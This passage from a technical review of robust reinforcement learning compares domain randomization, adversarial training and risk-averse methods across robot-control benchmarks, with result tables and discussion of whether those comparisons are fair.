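where the next state s′ depends on ξ. This equation is convenient because an algorithm can look for the worst ξ one step at a time. But an opponent with this freedom is at least as harmful as the worst fixed dynamics, since it can always choose the same ξ at every step, and it may be much more harmful.

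Suppose loose joints help a robot take off and stiff joints help it land. A jump earns 10 for taking off with loose joints, 10 for landing with stiff joints, and nothing otherwise. A careful step earns 3 in each phase regardless of stiffness. If the stiffness is fixed, the jump earns 10 in total and the careful step earns 6. An opponent that makes the joints stiff for take-off and loose for landing reduces the jump's total to 0. Training against this opponent therefore favours the careful step, which is the wrong choice for any real robot whose joint stiffness stays fixed.

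RRLS also makes it possible to test a policy against the opponent from its own training. Zouitine and colleagues did this for RARL and NR-MDP over ten episodes. The raw returns are set beside those from the mesh below:

| Robot | RARL, own opponent | RARL, average | RARL, worst case | NR-MDP, own opponent | NR-MDP, average | NR-MDP, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,900 | 4,651 | 960 | 5,580 | 4,198 | −745 |
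| HalfCheetah | −74 | 207 | −212 | 10,990 | 1,389 | −819 |
| Hopper | 1,040 | 276 | 170 | 3,140 | 340 | 6 |
| HumanoidStandup | 98,400 | 104,765 | 67,822 | 93,700 | 92,972 | 48,318 |
| Walker | 3,450 | 2,493 | 360 | 5,170 | 1,501 | 16 |

NR-MDP scores higher than RARL on four of the five robots when each method faces its own opponent, but NR-MDP has the lower worst-case return on all five. Zouitine and colleagues warn against comparing the own-opponent scores because RARL's opponent could change masses and friction, while NR-MDP's could only interfere with the motors of a robot with default dynamics.

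The opponents may also differ in skill. RARL's opponent could have reduced the hopper's return to about 170 by holding the parameters at the worst point of the mesh. The hopper's return against this opponent was 1,040, which is higher than its average over the whole mesh. On every robot, RARL's opponent reduced the return less than the worst fixed dynamics did, so it was not finding the worst case.

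A fairer method is to freeze each policy and train a new opponent against it. *UACER* (2025) does this, and also tests policies over a range of masses and friction values with no opponent. But even a new opponent may be too weak if researchers use the same settings for every policy. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tests six kinds of agent against 432 opponents that distort observations, each with different settings. Opponents that were effective against one agent often failed against others. The researchers therefore recommend tuning opponents to each agent, and eventually used more than 2,300 per agent.

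### Dynamics that change slowly

Some real dynamics do change during use, but gradually. A rod may stretch or lose mass as it wears, for example. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, limit the opponent to changes of this kind. They rescale each parameter to run from 0 to 1, and let the opponent choose a change b at each step:

ξₜ₊₁ = ξₜ + b, with ‖b‖ ≤ L.

L is 0.001 during training and in their main test. An episode has 1,000 steps, so the opponent can move one parameter across its full range only if it pushes in the same direction at every step.

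The team added this limit to M2TD3 and RARL, giving TC-M2TD3 and TC-RARL. They used the same robots, seeds and number of training steps as in RRLS. For the test with slow changes, they froze each policy and trained a new opponent against it for five million steps. They also repeated the fixed-dynamics tests:

| Method | Slow opponent | Fixed dynamics, worst case | Fixed dynamics, average |
|---|---|---|---|
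| TC-M2TD3 | **2.90** | **1.02** | **2.91** |
| DR | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| TC-RARL | 1.46 | 0.92 | 1.53 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TD3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RARL | −0.08 | 0.33 | −0.30 |

Domain randomization beats M2TD3 against the slow opponent, even though the researchers call this a worst-case test. On Ant, domain randomization earned 7,247 against the slow opponent, close to its average of 7,501 over fixed dynamics and far above its worst case of 20. On Hopper, the three figures were 1,642, 1,688 and 245. These returns suggest that the test mostly rewards good average performance, which could happen if most episodes start far from the worst dynamics and the opponent has little time to reach them. The raw and normalized scores for this test do not match exactly, but both put domain randomization clearly ahead of M2TD3 on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper.

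TC-M2TD3's results are more surprising because it beats two methods on the measures they are trained to optimize. Its average is better than domain randomization's (8,468 against 6,170 on HalfCheetah, for example), and its worst case is slightly better than M2TD3's. In principle, no policy should have a better average than one that fully solves domain randomization's problem, so domain randomization must not have found the best policy.

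TC-M2TD3 is still not the best choice for every robot. Its worst-case return on Ant was −271, against 2,323 for M2TD3, but the mean doesn't show this because of gains on the other four robots. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* also includes a version of TC-M2TD3 with a minimal form of memory: it receives the previous state and action. This version's mean average score was lower, at 2.23, but only because it did badly on HumanoidStandup. Excluding that robot, memory raised the mean from 2.8 to 3.1.

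### A cautious version of domain randomization

Clavier, Rachelson and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning*, add risk aversion to domain randomization by changing how the critic learns. An ordinary critic adjusts its estimate Q towards a target y, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, by reducing the squared error (y − Q)². The new version multiplies this error by

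- α if y is above Q,
- 1 − α if y is below Q.

With α = 0.5, the critic learns the mean as usual. With α = 0.2, targets below the critic's estimate count four times as much as targets above it. If the target is equally likely to be 0 or 100, the critic then learns 20 instead of 50, because 0.2 × 80 equals 0.8 × 20. This value is called an expectile.

The researchers train this critic with dynamics drawn at random for each episode. The critic doesn't receive the dynamics as input, so some of the variation in its targets comes from differences between them. The policy therefore probably becomes cautious about unknown dynamics as well as about chance.

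They tested the method on five robots with one, two or three varying parameters, which gives 15 tasks. They trained ten policies per task and ran 30 episodes at each test point:

| Comparison | Better worst case | Better average |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious DR against M2TD3 | 9 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Cautious DR against plain DR | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| M2TD3 against plain DR | 11 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

The cautious version looks like a good compromise because it roughly matches M2TD3 in the worst case, usually has a better average, and needs no opponent. Plain domain randomization still had a clearly higher average return on Ant and HalfCheetah. Clavier and colleagues think pessimism helps little on HalfCheetah, but they found it useful on Ant under the default dynamics.

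The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers tuned α and report the tuned results. The scores for M2TD3 and plain domain randomization also match those Tanabe and colleagues published two years earlier, so they do not independently confirm the order of those two methods. If two methods were equally good, one or the other would still win at least nine of 15 comparisons more often than not.

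Clavier and colleagues also designed a version that chooses α automatically by favouring values that improve the return from one episode to the next. This version doesn't work with domain randomization, because a low return may be due to a bad choice of α or to difficult dynamics in that episode.

In a separate test, the researchers trained the cautious critic only on the default dynamics. It had a better worst case than TD3 on all 15 tasks, but M2TD3 generally did better still, so caution alone was not a good substitute for training on varied dynamics.

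### Better worst cases than M2TD3's

M2TD3's score of 1.00 in RRLS is only a reference point, and much better worst-case scores are possible on some robots. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) presents IWOCS, which breaks the worst-case problem into a series of ordinary training problems, each with fixed dynamics. With friction and torso mass varying on Hopper, IWOCS had a worst-case return of about 3,270, compared with 533 for M2TD3 and 468 for domain randomization. IWOCS is not a general replacement for M2TD3, though, because it did worse on the two-parameter and three-parameter versions of Ant and HalfCheetah.

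*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports similar trouble with M2TD3, which got stuck at a poor policy on Hopper. On Walker, however, M2TD3 coped better with changed physics than the paper's own method, AD-RRL. On average, AD-RRL did as well as or better than M2TD3 and the other baselines, even though it trained for 1.5 million steps and they trained for three million.

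The extra training harmed some of the baselines. On both Walker and Hopper, domain randomization built on PPO did worse under changed physics after 3 million steps than after 1.5 million. The researchers attribute this to overfitting.

The length of training may affect which method wins, even if every method gets the same number of steps. TD3 and domain randomization learned Walker quickly at first in RRLS, while RARL's return settled only near the end of the five million steps. Shorter training would probably have made RARL look even worse.

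## Do the test dynamics lie inside the training range?

In RRLS, domain randomization and M2TD3 trained on exactly the test dynamics. A designer who can't do that may choose too narrow a range or vary the wrong parameter. Two papers from 2023 measure the effects of both mistakes on tasks with safety limits. Domain randomization stayed within the limits in 76% of cases when it varied the right parameter over half the test range, and in 55% when it varied the wrong one. An ordinary learner did so in 51%. Several methods that never varied the simulator's parameters did better than 76%, although domain randomization earned the most reward.

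### The Real-World RL suite

Both papers use tasks from the Real-World RL suite. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, built it to study why reinforcement learning is hard to use outside simulators. They list nine challenges:

1. Learning from few samples on a live system
2. Delays in sensors, motors or rewards
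3. Large numbers of state and action dimensions
4. Constraints that a policy should rarely or never break
5. Conditions that are partly hidden or that change
6. Rewards that combine several goals or specify them poorly
7. Choosing actions quickly enough
8. Learning from stored logs alone
9. Explaining the policy to the people who operate the system

The suite covers the first eight and leaves out explanation, which is hard to measure objectively. Despite the suite's name, all its tasks are simulated. *Gym4ReaL* (2025) notes that such suites imitate some difficulties of real tasks instead of addressing real problems directly.

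In the main experiments, a cart must swing up a pole, and a two-legged walker, a quadruped and a humanoid must walk. The highest possible return is 1,000. Users can vary three or four physical parameters per robot, such as pole length, torso density or friction.

The researchers trained two ordinary learners, D4PG and DMPO. D4PG is a version of DDPG whose critic predicts the whole distribution of returns instead of only the mean. DMPO has a similar critic but builds on MPO (maximum a posteriori policy optimization), which gives more weight to actions with high estimated returns and then fits the policy to them.

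The researchers first trained D4PG on robots with default parameters, then changed those parameters. Many of the changes made the policy fail completely. In a second experiment, they changed one parameter of each robot every episode during training. They either drew its value uniformly from a range or raised it in random steps and reset it at the upper limit, like a machine that wears out and gets repaired. Wider ranges slowed learning on every robot. This resembles domain randomization, but the researchers measured returns under the same changing conditions, so the experiment did not test transfer.

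Finally, they combined most of the challenges. In the easy version, actions and observations arrive three steps late and rewards ten steps late. Sensors occasionally freeze or drop out, and the physical parameters vary only slightly (the pole's length stays between 0.9 and 1.1, for example, with a default of 1). The mean returns were:

| Learner and difficulty | Cart-pole | Walker | Quadruped | Humanoid |
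|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4PG, no challenges | 860 | 983 | 999 | 934 |
| D4PG, easy | 482 | 514 | 788 | 103 |
| D4PG, hard | 108 | 60 | 281 | 1 |
| DMPO, no challenges | 859 | 978 | 998 | 788 |
| DMPO, easy | 464 | 474 | 568 | 1 |
| DMPO, hard | 138 | 63 | 145 | 1 |

The learners performed close to their best with any one of the easy challenges alone, so the drop in performance came from combining them. It's impossible to tell from these scores how much of that drop was due to changed dynamics.

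The original study did not compare robust methods, leaving that to later researchers. It discusses domain randomization and worst-case training as possible remedies and suggests CVaR for evaluating policies.

### Risk aversion without a second simulator

Queeney and Benosman used the suite to compare all three families. Their own method is RAMU (risk-averse model uncertainty). EPOpt has to run the policy in many simulators, but RAMU collects all its data under the nominal dynamics and then calculates how each step might have gone under different ones:

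1. Run the policy and store each step from a state s to the next state s′.
2. For each stored step, generate five altered next states, s + (s′ − s)(1 + x), drawing a separate x between −0.2 and 0.2 for each coordinate of the state.
3. Calculate the critic's usual target, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, for each altered version.
4. Sort the five targets from worst to best and average them, with more weight on the worst.
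5. Train the critic towards this weighted average, then update the policy as usual.

For example, if a joint turned 10 degrees, it turns between 8 and 12 degrees in the altered versions. A second critic estimates safety costs in the same way, with more weight on the highest costs.

The headline results use the Wang transform, not CVaR. It gives the i-th worst of the five targets the weight

g(i/5) − g((i − 1)/5), where g(u) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + 0.75)

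and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The weights come to about 46%, 23%, 15%, 10% and 6%. If the five targets are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, their weighted average is about 21, compared with an ordinary average of 30. CVaR at 20% would use only the worst target, 10. RAMU can also use CVaR, but these results are evidence for risk aversion in general and not for CVaR in particular.

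The altered steps are a crude substitute for changed physics. They only stretch or shrink the observed movement, so a joint that stayed still stays still in every version. The method also draws a new scaling factor x each time it uses a step, whereas a heavier leg would affect every step consistently. But the designer doesn't need to know which physical parameter will change.

### A worst-case version of the same idea

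Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, repeated the comparison with a method that looks for the worst alteration instead of drawing alterations at random. It trains a small network to choose the δ in

s + (s′ − s)(1 + δ)

that most reduces the estimated value of the next state. A second network chooses the δ that most increases the estimated cost. The typical size of δ is limited to 2% per coordinate. RAMU's alterations average 10%, but they are as likely to help the policy as to harm it.

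The name comes from how the researchers define the uncertainty set. The optimal transport cost between two distributions is the lowest total cost of moving probability from one to the other. The researchers make the cost of moving a next state depend on the percentage change in the movement that led to it. The set contains all dynamics within a certain transport cost of the nominal ones. They proved that, under mild assumptions, finding the worst dynamics in this set is equivalent to finding the worst alterations of observed next states.

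The goal is the same as in adversarial training, but the two networks alter only stored data, so they do not disturb the robot while it collects that data.

### How the test divided the dynamics

Both papers use five tasks: swinging up the pole, and walking and running with the two-legged walker and the quadruped. Each task sets a limit on the cart's position, the walker's joint speeds or the quadruped's joint angles. A policy counts as safe if it breaks the limit on at most 100 of the 1,000 steps in an episode.

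All the methods share one base learner. At each update, it uses MPO to raise the reward if recent costs are within the budget, and to lower the cost if they are not.

The tests vary one parameter per robot. Queeney and Benosman trained one version of domain randomization on that parameter and another on a different one:

| Robot | Tested parameter | Default | Test range | DR, right parameter | DR, wrong parameter |
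|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Pole length | 1.00 | 0.75–1.25 | 0.875–1.125 | Pole mass, 0.05–0.15 |
| Walker | Torso length | 0.30 | 0.10–0.50 | 0.20–0.40 | Friction, 0.40–1.00 |
| Quadruped | Torso density | 1,000 | 500–1,500 | 750–1,250 | Friction, 1.00–2.00 |

The papers call the two versions "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution". The first label is a little misleading, because that version trains only on the middle half of the test range, so the outer half is out of range for it too. The second, wrong-parameter version shares only the nominal dynamics with the test.

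The adversary comes from Tessler and colleagues' variant, in which it occasionally replaces the policy's action. In the first paper, it does so 5% of the time during training and learns to raise the cost. The second paper adds a version that replaces the action 10% of the time. The researchers trained each method for a million steps with five seeds and ran ten episodes at each test setting.

### More reward or more safety

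The table combines the results of the two papers. Reward and cost are relative to those of ordinary safe reinforcement learning on the same task and test dynamics:

| Method | Dynamics in training | Safe cases | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe RL | Nominal | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU | Nominal | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| RAMU, no risk aversion | Nominal | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Optimal transport | Nominal | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
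| Adversary, 5% | Nominal, with interference | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Adversary, 10% | Nominal, with interference | **88%** | 0.95 | **0.28** |
| DR, right parameter | Half the test range | 76% | **1.14** | 0.72 |
| DR, wrong parameter | Range of another parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |

Domain randomization with the right parameter earned the most reward but broke the safety limit in nearly a quarter of cases. Queeney and colleagues suggest that this is because it aims for good average performance. Suppose a policy has a safety cost of 50 under half of the training dynamics and 150 under the other half. Its average cost of 100 meets the limit, so the base learner does not make it safer, even though it is unsafe under half of the dynamics.

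The policy trained with domain randomization earned good rewards in all the test cases, but in Walker Run and Quadruped Run it did not reliably meet the safety limits under dynamics outside its training range. A stricter budget during training, perhaps 70 instead of 100, might fix this. Neither paper tests this, so it isn't clear how much of the extra reward domain randomization would keep if it had to be as safe as the other methods.

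Randomizing a parameter other than the one changed in the test raised the share of safe cases by only four percentage points overall, and on the cart-pole it led to more unsafe cases than ordinary training. Training with different pole masses evidently did not prepare the policy for different pole lengths.

RAMU gets most of its gain without risk aversion. Averaging the five altered targets equally raises the share of safe cases from 51% to 74%, and weighting them towards the worst adds another six percentage points. The main benefit may come from simply training the critic on varied next states. Risk aversion still improved all three scores, so here it didn't reduce average reward.

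The adversary's results depend on how often it intervenes. Raising the rate from 5% to 10% increased safety by six points but reduced the reward from slightly above that of ordinary training to slightly below it. The adversary did especially well on the two quadruped tasks, while RAMU was safer than the 5% adversary on the other three. With only five tasks, adding another quadruped task could change the overall ranking.

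In the second paper's significance tests, the optimal transport method was safer than RAMU, the 5% adversary and domain randomization, and about as safe as the 10% adversary. The papers do not test RAMU, the 5% adversary and domain randomization against one another. Their shares of safe cases (80% for RAMU, 82% for the 5% adversary and 76% for domain randomization) are too close to rank with confidence after five training runs per task.

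RAMU may also have benefited indirectly from knowledge of the test. Queeney and Benosman tried alterations averaging from 5% to 20% on two of the tasks and reported the results on the test dynamics. Larger alterations made the policies safer but reduced their reward. The researchers chose 10% because it gave strong safety without much loss of reward. They report no similar search for the best width for domain randomization's ranges.

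On the quadruped tasks, policies trained with the 10% adversary had almost no safety violations after training but the most during it, because the adversary's interference made the robot break its limits. The optimal transport method had the fewest violations during training. This is a serious advantage when training on a real machine, but not in a simulator, where violations do no damage.

### Policies that detect unfamiliar dynamics

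A single policy may be able to switch between performing well inside the training range and being robust outside it. *GRAM* (Queeney, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes such a policy for a four-legged robot. A network estimates the dynamics from the robot's recent movements and measures how uncertain the estimate is. The policy adapts to the estimated dynamics when uncertainty is low and shifts towards a robust mode as uncertainty rises. It learned the robust mode by training against an opponent that pushes the robot.

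GRAM's design responds to a trade-off that its researchers see in earlier methods. Policies that learn to identify the dynamics are reliable only within their training range. Adversarial training helps outside that range but often makes the policy too conservative inside it. GRAM still depends on its network detecting unfamiliar dynamics. If those dynamics produce movements similar to the ones in training, the policy may adapt to a wrong estimate with high confidence.

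### One simulator against many on a quadruped

Zhang, Wang and Boedecker (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization*, also train on one set of dynamics, but use a penalty instead of altered steps. Suppose that the estimated value of the next state falls by 5 for every unit increase in some parameter w, and that w may be wrong by up to 0.2. In the worst case, the value is then about 1 lower than the estimate. The method subtracts this loss directly, so the critic's target is in essence

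y = r + γV(s′) − α‖∇V‖,

where V is the estimated value, ∇V measures how sensitive it is to the parameters, and α sets the size of the uncertainty set. The calculation treats the value as changing in a straight line, so it is accurate only for small changes.

In the tested version, the parameters are the average next state predicted by a simple local model, rather than masses or friction. The penalty is therefore large wherever a small error in the next state would matter a lot. The best variant also allows more uncertainty in the coordinates that affect the value most.

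The researchers built the method on SAC and tested it on six tasks from the Real-World RL suite, with four parameters per task and 20 values per parameter. At each value, they took the 10th percentile of 100 episode returns, then averaged over the values. Unlucky episodes and bad training runs lower this score, but averaging over the dynamics can hide failures at one end of the range.

The best variant had the highest average rank on four tasks, tied for first on quadruped running and came second on walker walking. It raised plain SAC's score from 684 to 970 when friction changed in quadruped walking, but lowered it from 607 to 515 when joint damping changed in walker standing. A standard penalty on the size of the critic's weights, which is unrelated to dynamics, gave a score of 907 on the quadruped friction test. Much of the improvement on that test may therefore come from ordinary regularization.

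These scores are not comparable with those of Queeney and Benosman, even for the same robots. Zhang and colleagues varied the pole's length from 0.3 to 3.0 instead of 0.75 to 1.25, and the quadruped's torso density from 500 to 10,000 instead of 500 to 1,500. Specifying a test therefore requires giving the parameter ranges as well as the name of the suite.

For a comparison with domain randomization, they used the Unitree A1, a real four-legged robot. Domain randomization varied the following parameters, while the penalty method and plain SAC used the defaults:

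| Parameter | Default | DR training range |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 12 kg | 10–14 kg |
| Centre of mass | 0 cm | −0.2 to 0.2 cm |
| Motor strength, relative to default | 1.0 | 0.8–1.2 |
| Motor friction | 1.0 | 0.8–1.2 |
| Sensor delay | 0 ms | 0–40 ms |

The paper lists the same ranges for the real robot, so training with domain randomization used the researchers' best estimate of what the robot would be like. This is good engineering practice, but it is also the most favourable case for the method.

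Each policy ran for 50 episodes on the robot. The penalty method made the robot stand, which plain SAC could not do, and the researchers conclude that the method can replace domain randomization for this simple task. Domain randomization was better at locomotion. There, the penalty method bent and moved all the robot's legs but did much worse than in simulation.

Sensor delay may explain part of the difference. The robot receives a new command about every 30 milliseconds, so with a 40-millisecond delay the policy acts on information more than one command interval old. Domain randomization included such delays in training. Protecting a policy against small errors in the next state is probably a poor substitute for that training, especially on a moving robot.

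Domain randomization also slowed learning, and the researchers report that they had earlier struggled to set its ranges. The policy failed to learn even in simulation when they varied the gain of the motor controller widely, and it did not transfer to the robot when they varied the gain only a little.

### Should every method get the same simulators?

These comparisons give different methods different amounts of information. There are roughly four levels of access:

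| What the method uses in training | Examples |
|---|---|
| Undisturbed data from one set of dynamics | RAMU, optimal transport, uncertainty set regularization |
| One set of dynamics, with an opponent that interferes | RARL with forces, NR-MDP, adversary populations |
| A few chosen alternatives to the nominal dynamics | Robust MPO |
| Any dynamics in a range | Domain randomization, EPOpt, M2TD3 |

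*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019) introduces Robust MPO. Its policy acts only in the nominal dynamics, but for each update a simulator also calculates the next state under three alternatives, such as three pole lengths, and the critic learns from the worst of them. Tanabe and colleagues point out that this method, unlike their own M2TD3, doesn't require interaction with every setting in the uncertainty set.

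The argument for equal access is that if only one method's designer knows what will vary, readers could easily mistake the benefit of that knowledge for the benefit of the method. The two versions of domain randomization use the same algorithm and differ only in what the designer knew, yet their shares of safe cases differ by 21 percentage points. The right-parameter version and RAMU have different training goals, but their shares differ by only four points.

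Because their robust policies learned from more next states than the ordinary ones, Mankowitz and colleagues also gave the ordinary learner many more samples and more varied ones. It still did poorly on the three unseen settings in each test. They also trained a "soft-robust" version, which is a useful control because it has the same information as the robust version but averages over the three alternatives instead of taking the worst. Both versions beat the ordinary learner, which suggests that much of the benefit came from learning from the alternatives. In a separate experiment, the worst-case approach also beat domain randomization.

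Equal access can also be unfair, because restricting every method to one set of dynamics would rule out domain randomization. An engineer with a good simulator can change a robot's mass by editing one number and has no reason to give that up. This engineer wants to know which method gives the best policy with the tools available. A benchmark for this purpose should let each method use whatever it needs, provided that the benchmark reports what each one used.

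Other engineers don't have such a simulator. Theirs may be too slow or inaccurate, or they may have to train on the machine itself. Zhang and colleagues give the example of transferring a policy from one real robot to another that is slightly different. Engineers can't randomize the first robot's mass every episode, and letting an opponent interfere with it could be dangerous. For these engineers, RAMU's 80% is more relevant than domain randomization's 76%, and would be even if domain randomization had scored higher.

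The two kinds of comparison therefore measure different things, and only those with equal access can show which training goal is better. Some of the earlier experiments provide equal access, such as the comparison of ε values in EPOpt and that of domain randomization with M2TD3 in RRLS. The RAMU experiments do not, but they could, because Queeney and Benosman's framework works with any distribution of dynamics from which the designer can sample next states, including the settings used for domain randomization. Running RAMU on those settings would show whether risk aversion can make domain randomization safer without losing its advantage in reward.

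## Does robustness to one disturbance carry over to another?

Many robust methods train against a different disturbance from the one they will meet in use. RARL's opponent pushes the robot and NR-MDP's interferes with its motors, while engineers often worry about errors in mass and friction. The evidence suggests that protection sometimes carries over, but not reliably. In one set of cart-pole tests, training against pushes helped with changed parameters only when the opponent was strong, and training against motor interference barely helped. Randomizing the parameters also protected the policy against pushes.

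### The case for and against stand-ins

Pinto and colleagues want a walker trained on carpet to cope with ice too, and they use pushes as a stand-in for the change in surface. Tessler and colleagues use altered motor commands as a stand-in for errors in a robot's mass. They see an advantage in the designer having to choose only the opponent's share of control, but acknowledge that their approach can't handle every kind of worst case.

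Others think robustness is more specific to the type of disturbance used in training. According to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), altering an agent's actions prepares it for imprecise control, but not directly for a changed environment. Gu and colleagues partly blame the failures of robust policies in practice on designs that address only one type of disturbance. However, Chen and colleagues found that a method's stated target does not reliably predict its strengths, so we can't assume that each method is best against the disturbance it trained on.

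Earlier results are mixed. Training against altered motor commands worked well for adversary populations on the hopper's mixed-friction tests, but NR-MDP, which also trains this way, did worse overall than plain TD3 in RRLS. *Taming the Adversary* trained a policy against an opponent that only applied forces. On a double pendulum, this policy had the lowest cost of all the methods compared, including domain randomization, for eight of nine combinations of masses. Its advantage was smaller on a single pendulum.

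### What a push can imitate

*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) provides a suite that can directly test whether robustness to one disturbance carries over to another. It simulates a cart-pole and two simplified quadrotors, one that only moves up and down and one that flies in a vertical plane. Each has to hold a position or follow a path. Users can change masses and lengths, push the robot, or disturb its actions and observations.

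The cart-pole's equations of motion show why some changes are easier to imitate than others. When the pole is nearly upright and barely rotating, they reduce to

pole's angular acceleration = (gθ − F/M) / (kl),

cart's acceleration = (F − m × l × pole's angular acceleration) / M,

where θ is the pole's angle, F the motor force, M the total mass, m the pole's mass, l half the pole's length and g gravity. The factor k depends only on the masses.

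An opponent that adds force to the motor can't reproduce the effect of a longer pole. Doubling the pole's length halves its angular acceleration but leaves the cart's acceleration unchanged, because the product of length and angular acceleration stays the same. Adding force to the motor changes both accelerations. A heavier cart is easier to imitate if the pole is light, because the opponent can work against the motor.

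Yuan and colleagues' cart-pole results fit this analysis. They trained RAP, the method with a population of opponents, against interference with the motor force. The policy performed well under noise in that force but less well when the pole length changed. PPO trained with randomized pole lengths was more robust to length changes than plain PPO. Two controllers that used a physics model also seemed less affected by the wrong length than the learned policies, even though the model was inexact.

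### Plain PPO against the adversarial methods

Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) used the suite for a larger comparison in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*. They trained PPO, SAC, RARL and RAP to balance the cart-pole, then tested the trained policies with three disturbances: a push on the pole, an extra force on top of the motor's, and an error added to the observations. Each disturbance took five forms, from random noise to repeating waves. They raised its strength until the policies failed, averaging results over 25 episodes at each strength.

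| Form of disturbance | Push on the pole | Motor force | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | Little difference | RAP best | PPO best at high strengths |
| Step (sudden and lasting) | RARL slightly ahead | PPO best | PPO best |
| Impulse (sudden and brief) | PPO best | RAP worst | Little effect on any method |
| Sawtooth wave | Little difference | PPO best | All fail quickly |
| Triangle wave | Little difference | PPO best | All fail even sooner |

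PPO has no special mechanism for robustness, but it matched or beat the adversarial methods in most of these tests. For example, it kept nearly its full score under a steady extra motor force of up to 5 newtons. The researchers concluded that the robust methods were not consistently much better than ordinary ones.

Small differences in these tests mean little. Glossop (2022), in a blog post about the comparison titled *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, names RARL rather than RAP as the best method under white noise in the motor force, and puts PPO rather than RARL ahead under a step push.

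The score can also favor a policy that fails, because it is an average per time step and an episode ends early if the policy fails. A policy that averages 0.9 per step for 20 steps and then drops the pole scores higher than one that averages 0.8 per step and keeps the pole up for all 250 steps. Glossop noticed this with SAC, which sometimes scored higher than the other methods because it failed quickly.

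In this comparison, the researchers call pushes on the pole "dynamics" disturbances, but they keep the masses and lengths fixed. They test changes to the masses and lengths in the paper's supplement.

### Stronger opponents

The supplement measures error, the root-mean-square distance from the target state, so lower is better. RARL's opponent pushed the pole, while RAP's interfered with the motor. The researchers trained both methods with opponents of four strengths:

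| Method and opponent's strength | No disturbance | Motor noise, SD 1 | Motor noise, SD 3 | Pushes up to 1 | Pushes up to 3 | Parameters × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.215 | **0.197** | 0.264 | 20.1 | 25.5 | 17.6 |
| RARL, 0.01 | 0.526 | 0.247 | 0.337 | 16.5 | 27.4 | 17.9 |
| RARL, 0.1 | 4.744 | 3.587 | 5.027 | 21.7 | 26.9 | 18.0 |
| RARL, 0.5 | 2.978 | 2.107 | 2.279 | **8.1** | **11.5** | **5.8** |
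| RARL, 1.0 | 6.845 | 7.092 | 6.463 | 9.5 | 12.7 | 6.3 |
| RAP, 0.01 | 0.225 | 0.226 | 0.798 | 16.4 | 25.1 | 16.9 |
| RAP, 0.1 | **0.211** | 0.211 | **0.256** | 19.6 | 26.4 | 16.9 |
| RAP, 0.5 | 0.244 | 0.478 | 1.582 | 19.8 | 28.2 | 17.6 |
| RAP, 1.0 | 0.226 | 0.231 | 0.269 | 19.5 | 27.0 | 17.4 |

With an opponent of strength 0.5, RARL's error under changed parameters was a third of PPO's, although the parameters never changed in training. RAP gained almost nothing on the same test. RARL's improvement is the best evidence in the comparison for Pinto and colleagues' hypothesis. It makes physical sense, because pushing a light pole mainly changes how the pole rotates, as changing its length does.

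But with no disturbance, RARL's error was 14 times PPO's, so an engineer who expects the real cart-pole to be close to the simulated one should prefer PPO. RARL's benefit also depended on the opponent's strength. With an opponent strength of 0.01 or 0.1, RARL did no better than PPO on changed parameters. In a separate test over a grid of pole lengths and masses, RARL, RAP and PPO performed similarly.

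RAP barely improved on PPO even under motor noise, the disturbance closest to its training. PPO was slightly better at the lower noise level, and RAP's best version was slightly better at the higher one.

### Randomized parameters and risk aversion

Glossop and colleagues also trained PPO with domain randomization over three ranges. The narrow range covered pole lengths from 0.3 to 0.7, the medium one from 0.1 to 1.0 and the wide one from 0.1 to 3.0, with a default of 0.5. The masses of the pole and cart varied too. The errors were:

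| Test | PPO | DR, narrow | DR, medium | DR, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0.18 | **0.15** | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Parameters × 1.5 | 17.3 | 11.4 | 0.33 | **0.18** |
| Parameters × 8 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 5.1 | **3.6** |
| Observation and motor noise | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | **0.35** |
| Pushes on the pole | 20.6 | 10.0 | 2.3 | **1.5** |

The large gains in the second row are unsurprising, because parameters at 1.5 times their defaults lie inside the medium and wide ranges. In the last row, domain randomization reduced the error under pushes from 20.6 to 1.5, even though its training included no pushes on the pole. RARL's training did include pushes, and its lowest error was 8.1. That figure comes from a separate set of runs, but PPO's error was nearly the same in both sets, so the pushes were probably similar.

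Robustness to changed parameters therefore carried over to pushes better than the reverse. The researchers suggest that wide randomization may act as a regularizer. Another possible reason is that a policy that balances poles of many lengths has to correct errors in a way that works at many speeds, which would also help after a push.

The supplement also includes two methods that train for CVaR under the default dynamics. WCPG (worst cases policy gradient) assumes that returns are normally distributed, and RAAC estimates their quantiles. With parameters at 1.5 times their defaults, WCPG's error was between 5.7 and 10.3, depending on α, compared with 17.7 for PPO. WCPG also had a lower error than PPO under pushes and noise, without having trained on either.

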